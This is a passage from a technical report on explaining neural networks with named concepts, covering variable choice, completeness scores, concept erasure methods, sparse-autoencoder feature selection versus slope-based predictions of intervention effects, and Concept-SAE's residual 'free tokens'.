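Blanchard (2020), in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, replies that Franklin-Hall has misread the requirement, and that interventionism already has a reason to reject the long "or" explanation. The purpose of an explanation is to identify interventions that would have changed the outcome. "Red" is specific enough to identify the colour of the card as the thing to change. The long version doesn't show whether to change the card, stop the tickling or take away the food. "Scarlet rather than cyan" gives no information about any other colour, whereas "red" is general enough to cover all the values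 that matter.

The reply applies only to single events, and Blanchard thinks a list of all the triggers is a good answer to "Why do pigeons peck?" The right amount of detail therefore depends partly on the question. Likewise, an explanation of why a language model refused a particular request should identify what in the request made the difference, but an explanation of what makes the model refuse in general should list all the triggers.

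*A model based approach to the problem of variable choice* defends choosing variables according to what the available measurements, data and modelling techniques allow. Researchers who explain image classifiers often do this, using the Broden labels because the outlines are already drawn. Greene (2020), in *Nomadic concepts, variable choice, and the social sciences*, finds Woodward's criteria hard to apply where the concepts themselves are in dispute, as "harmful intent" surely is. Anyone explaining a model will probably have to work with imperfect variables and then check how much those variables leave out.

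### Comparing with an unrestricted predictor

The ceiling on fidelity suggests a simple check. Fit a readable formula to the listed variables, fit the most flexible predictor available to the same variables, and compare both with the model. Yeh and colleagues' completeness score puts such comparisons on a common scale:

completeness = (accuracy from concepts − chance) / (model accuracy − chance).

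Suppose that a model is 95% accurate on a yes/no task where guessing is right half the time, and that a flexible predictor using only the concepts is 85% accurate. The flexible predictor's score is (0.85 − 0.5)/(0.95 − 0.5) = 0.78. If a readable formula using the same concepts is 75% accurate, its score is 0.56. Half of the formula's 0.44 shortfall comes from its simplicity, and the other half comes from information that the concepts lack or that the flexible predictor failed to extract. The 67% figure for the preference data came from a similar calculation using AUC instead of accuracy.

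The score depends on what counts as chance. If 80% of the correct answers are "no", always answering "no" is right 80% of the time, and the same accuracies of 0.85 and 0.95 give a score of (0.85 − 0.8)/(0.95 − 0.8) = 0.33.

The score also compares how often the model and a concept-based predictor are right, not how often they agree. A model with 95% accuracy and a concept-based predictor with 85% could disagree on anything from 10% to 20% of inputs. If the concepts come from expert labels, they might predict the right answer better than the model does, and the score would then exceed 1 even if the model used none of them. For explaining the model's behaviour, including its mistakes, a better measure is how well the concepts predict its outputs. Even then, a high score can come from concepts that stand in for a missing one, or from soft concept scores that leak other information.

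### Erasing the whole list

Another approach is to remove the concepts and see what the model can still do. Canizales and colleagues erase every listed concept from the activations for an image and record whether the prediction changes. The vocabulary's score is the share of images whose prediction changes. If most predictions stay the same, the model must be using something that isn't on the list.

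Their words came from a set of about 13,000 that are common in image captions. They removed function words and near-duplicates, which left 1,500, and ranked these by how strongly each registered in the model's activations on average. They then tested the first 50 words, the first 150 and so on, using three methods of erasure:

- Orthogonal erasure moves the activations the shortest distance that brings every erased concept's score to zero.
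- SpLiCE rewrites the activations as a sum of a few concept directions and drops the erased ones.
- LEACE makes the smallest change that prevents any linear classifier from detecting the concept.

With CLIP as the classifier, 50 concepts scored 0.875 under LEACE but less than 0.5 under the other two methods. With 150 concepts, all three methods scored at least 0.75. "Erase these 50 concepts" is thus an ambiguous intervention, much like "lower total cholesterol". Part of the difference may instead arise because Canizales and colleagues don't count an image as a success if SpLiCE's rewriting alone changes the prediction, and 50 concepts may often be too few to rewrite the activations accurately.

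The test can also be too easy to pass. CLIP's activations have 512 dimensions, and orthogonal erasure removes one for each independent concept. A list of 512 unrelated phrases could remove everything and score well, whatever the phrases meant. The number of concepts isn't all that matters, though. When the researchers ranked words by their frequency in captions, 150 words scored below 0.375 under two of the methods, and it took 650 to reach 0.75. But ranking words by their strength in the activations favours those whose removal does the most damage, so random directions of equal strength would be a better comparison.

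Some of the resulting explanations look odd, such as "fairy" and "coal", which were among the five that applied to the most images in a set of satellite photographs of crops. The classifier may be relying on something irrelevant, or these words may lie close to the direction of a visual pattern that the vocabulary doesn't name. The explanations also cover only images on which erasing the whole vocabulary changed the prediction, so they leave out any image that the model recognises by something outside the vocabulary.

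### Reading the errors and trying another list

Most of the networks in this report always give the same output for the same input, so an explanation's errors in predicting those outputs must come from missing variables or from a formula that doesn't make full use of the variables it has. The errors can't be noise, although many small omissions together can look like it.

One can look for structure in the errors by sorting new inputs by the size of the error and reading the worst cases alongside some ordinary ones. If the worst cases seem to share a property, one can label it and check whether it predicts the error on further inputs. McGrath and colleagues noticed AlphaZero's capturable queens by reading outliers this way.

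In the earlier example where C stands in for the missing U, the formula 0.8C + 0.1 is off by 0.1 when C and U agree and by 0.9 when they differ, so the largest errors are the cases that separate them. Reading the largest errors is much less useful when the list of variables contains many good stand-ins, because large errors become rare. If C always equalled U in the data, there would be no errors to read. People also easily see patterns in a dozen examples that may not hold more widely, so the check on further inputs matters.

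Explaining the same behaviour in a second vocabulary may reveal what the first one leaves out. A difference in words, such as "ice rink" and "road" for Ramaswamy and colleagues' hockey arena, doesn't prove that either explanation is wrong, since two vocabularies can carry the same information, as they do in Othello. A better test is to run the model on inputs for which the two explanations predict different outputs, such as a picture of an ice rink with no road.

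Agreement between two lists of variables is reassuring only if both lists don't omit the same variable. For example, two lists from language models would probably both miss the caption shortcut that Kim and colleagues planted.

### Do selection scores find the features that matter?

Researchers usually select learned features by how closely their activations follow a behaviour, and then use them to change the behaviour. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, show that how closely a feature follows a behaviour doesn't generally determine what changing the feature will do. In their smallest example, two activations are always equal and the output copies the second one. A regression on the first activation gives it a weight of 1 and predicts every output correctly, but increasing that activation doesn't change the output. No amount of data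 collected without intervening could reveal this, because the two activations are equal in every observation.

The model's own slopes do reveal it. For a planned edit Δ(h) to the activations h, the predicted effect on the output F is

average of Δ(h) · ∇F(h),

where ∇F(h) lists how steeply the output rises with each activation. This is the attribution method from the section on learning features, applied to a specific edit.

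Guo and colleagues tested this prediction on four language models, using one SAE at one layer of each model. The eleven tasks included naming capitals, giving antonyms and two-digit subtraction. They selected features on 7,063 prompts and used 1,755 others to measure the features' effects. For comparison, they used a linear probe that predicts the output from how strongly a feature's direction is present at the last token.

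One prompt was "In Turkey, people commonly speak", which Gemma 2 9B continued with "Turkish" with a probability of 0.349. Removing the feature that FDFI, a recent method for ranking features by importance, had put first barely changed this. Removing the one it had ranked 23rd raised the probability to 0.403, although the edit was only a quarter of the size. The researchers picked this example afterwards as an illustration, but the overall results point the same way:

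| Model | Slope predicts the right direction of change | Probe predicts the right direction of change | Slope-based effect as a share of the probe's weight (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% | 4.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 91% | 22% | 3.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 93% | 17% | 2.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97% | 35% | 3.2% |

The first two percentage columns are for removing single features, in cases where removal had some effect. The last column is for adding a feature's direction.

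The probes did worse than a coin flip partly because the scoring counts a prediction of no change as wrong. In GPT-2 and the Gemma models, about a third of the feature-task pairs that FDFI selected had a noticeable effect according to the slopes but almost none according to the probe. Nearly all the features in these pairs were never active at the last token, the only one the probe reads. In Llama the share was 4%, so the scoring explains less there, though that result is based on only 23 pairs.

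Guo and colleagues divide the gap between probe and intervention results into three parts. First, a straight line fitted across prompts may differ from the model's local slope if the response is curved. Second, other activations may rise and fall with the feature across prompts but not be changed by the edit, which is omitted-variable bias again. Third, when the edit removes a feature, the size of the edit varies from prompt to prompt, and the model's sensitivity to it may vary too.

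Guo and colleagues also chose sets of up to ten features for each task and removed them on new prompts. Sets chosen by slope had larger average effects than sets chosen by correlation, rank tests or probe weights for every model and task, and larger average effects than the importance method's sets in three of the four models. The comparison favours slopes because they estimate the same quantity that the researchers then measured, but it does show that the usual scores often miss the features with the largest effects. The researchers still recommend those scores for finding candidates.

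Predictions from slopes can be far off for large edits. When the researchers pushed features to five times their highest natural activation, the predictions were off by more than half of the actual effect in most cases, so anyone planning a large edit has to run it to learn its effect. Slopes also miss features that duplicate each other's effect, as in the earlier refusal example.

An edit to a model's activations needs a comparison, because almost any large change to them can disrupt the model. The usual comparison is to remove the same number of randomly chosen features that are about as active. If removing ten chosen features cuts refusals from 90% to 40%, and removing ten random ones cuts them to 80%, the choice of features accounts for 40 of the 50 points. But a successful intervention shows only that the chosen features matter, and others that matter just as much may have been left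 out.

### Leaving room for what the list lacks

Instead of looking for a complete list, designers can give the unlisted remainder a channel of its own:

f(x) ≈ g(φ(x)) + r(h),

where φ(x) holds the named concepts and r can use anything in the activations h. Espinosa Zarlenga's bird classifier works on a similar principle, with 22 concepts and 500 unlabelled activations. Switching off the extra channel and measuring the loss of accuracy gives a direct estimate of how much the model depends on it.

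How much weight the concepts and the remainder each get depends on how the designer fits them. In the example with U and C, fitting the concept first gives C a weight of 0.8 and leaves the rest to the remainder, r. Fitting both together lets r supply U, and C's weight falls to 0. Both versions predict every output correctly, so the designer has to change C while holding U fixed to find out which one describes the model. Adding a remainder improves accuracy but gives up the main benefit of a concept bottleneck, that the answer depends only on the named concepts. If a doctor corrects a concept, the remainder may still rely on the old value.

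Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-SAE*, build a dictionary along these lines for image models. A vision-language model first labels whether each concept, such as "beard", is present, and a segmentation model outlines where it is. The researchers then train the dictionary in three stages:

1. An encoder learns to predict each concept's presence and outline from the activations.
2. With the encoder frozen, a decoder learns to rebuild the activations from the concepts alone, giving ĥ_concept.
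3. A set of 36 "free tokens" learns, without labels, to supply what is missing.

The loss in the third stage is, apart from constant weights,

L = ‖ĥ_free + ĥ_concept − h‖² + Σᵢ |zᵢ|,

where ĥ_free is the free tokens' part of the reconstruction and zᵢ are their activations.

When the list contained only facial concepts, the concept part rebuilt the face in a photograph better than the background. The error on the background was 1.4 to 1.5 times the error on the face, compared with about 1.0 times for an earlier method without outlines. The researchers also took images of men that a classifier had labelled as women, raised the concept scores for "beard" and "Adam's apple", rebuilt the activations from the new scores and ran the rest of the classifier on them. This corrected many of the predictions, which shows that the concept scores can change the answer, but not that missing beards caused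 the original mistakes.

Ding and colleagues describe the two parts of the dictionary as orthogonal, meaning that they don't overlap. But the loss doesn't stop a free token from also carrying information about beards. The main safeguard is the order of training. The named concepts are trained first, so any information they share with something unlisted goes to them first, as it does when C is fitted first.

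Unlike an ordinary SAE, Concept-SAE needs labels, so mistakes by the labelling models can end up in the concepts. People still have to interpret the free tokens, and Ding and colleagues found their readable examples by searching by hand. The method suits concepts that have an outline in a picture, such as a beard, and they leave textures and abstract concepts to future work.
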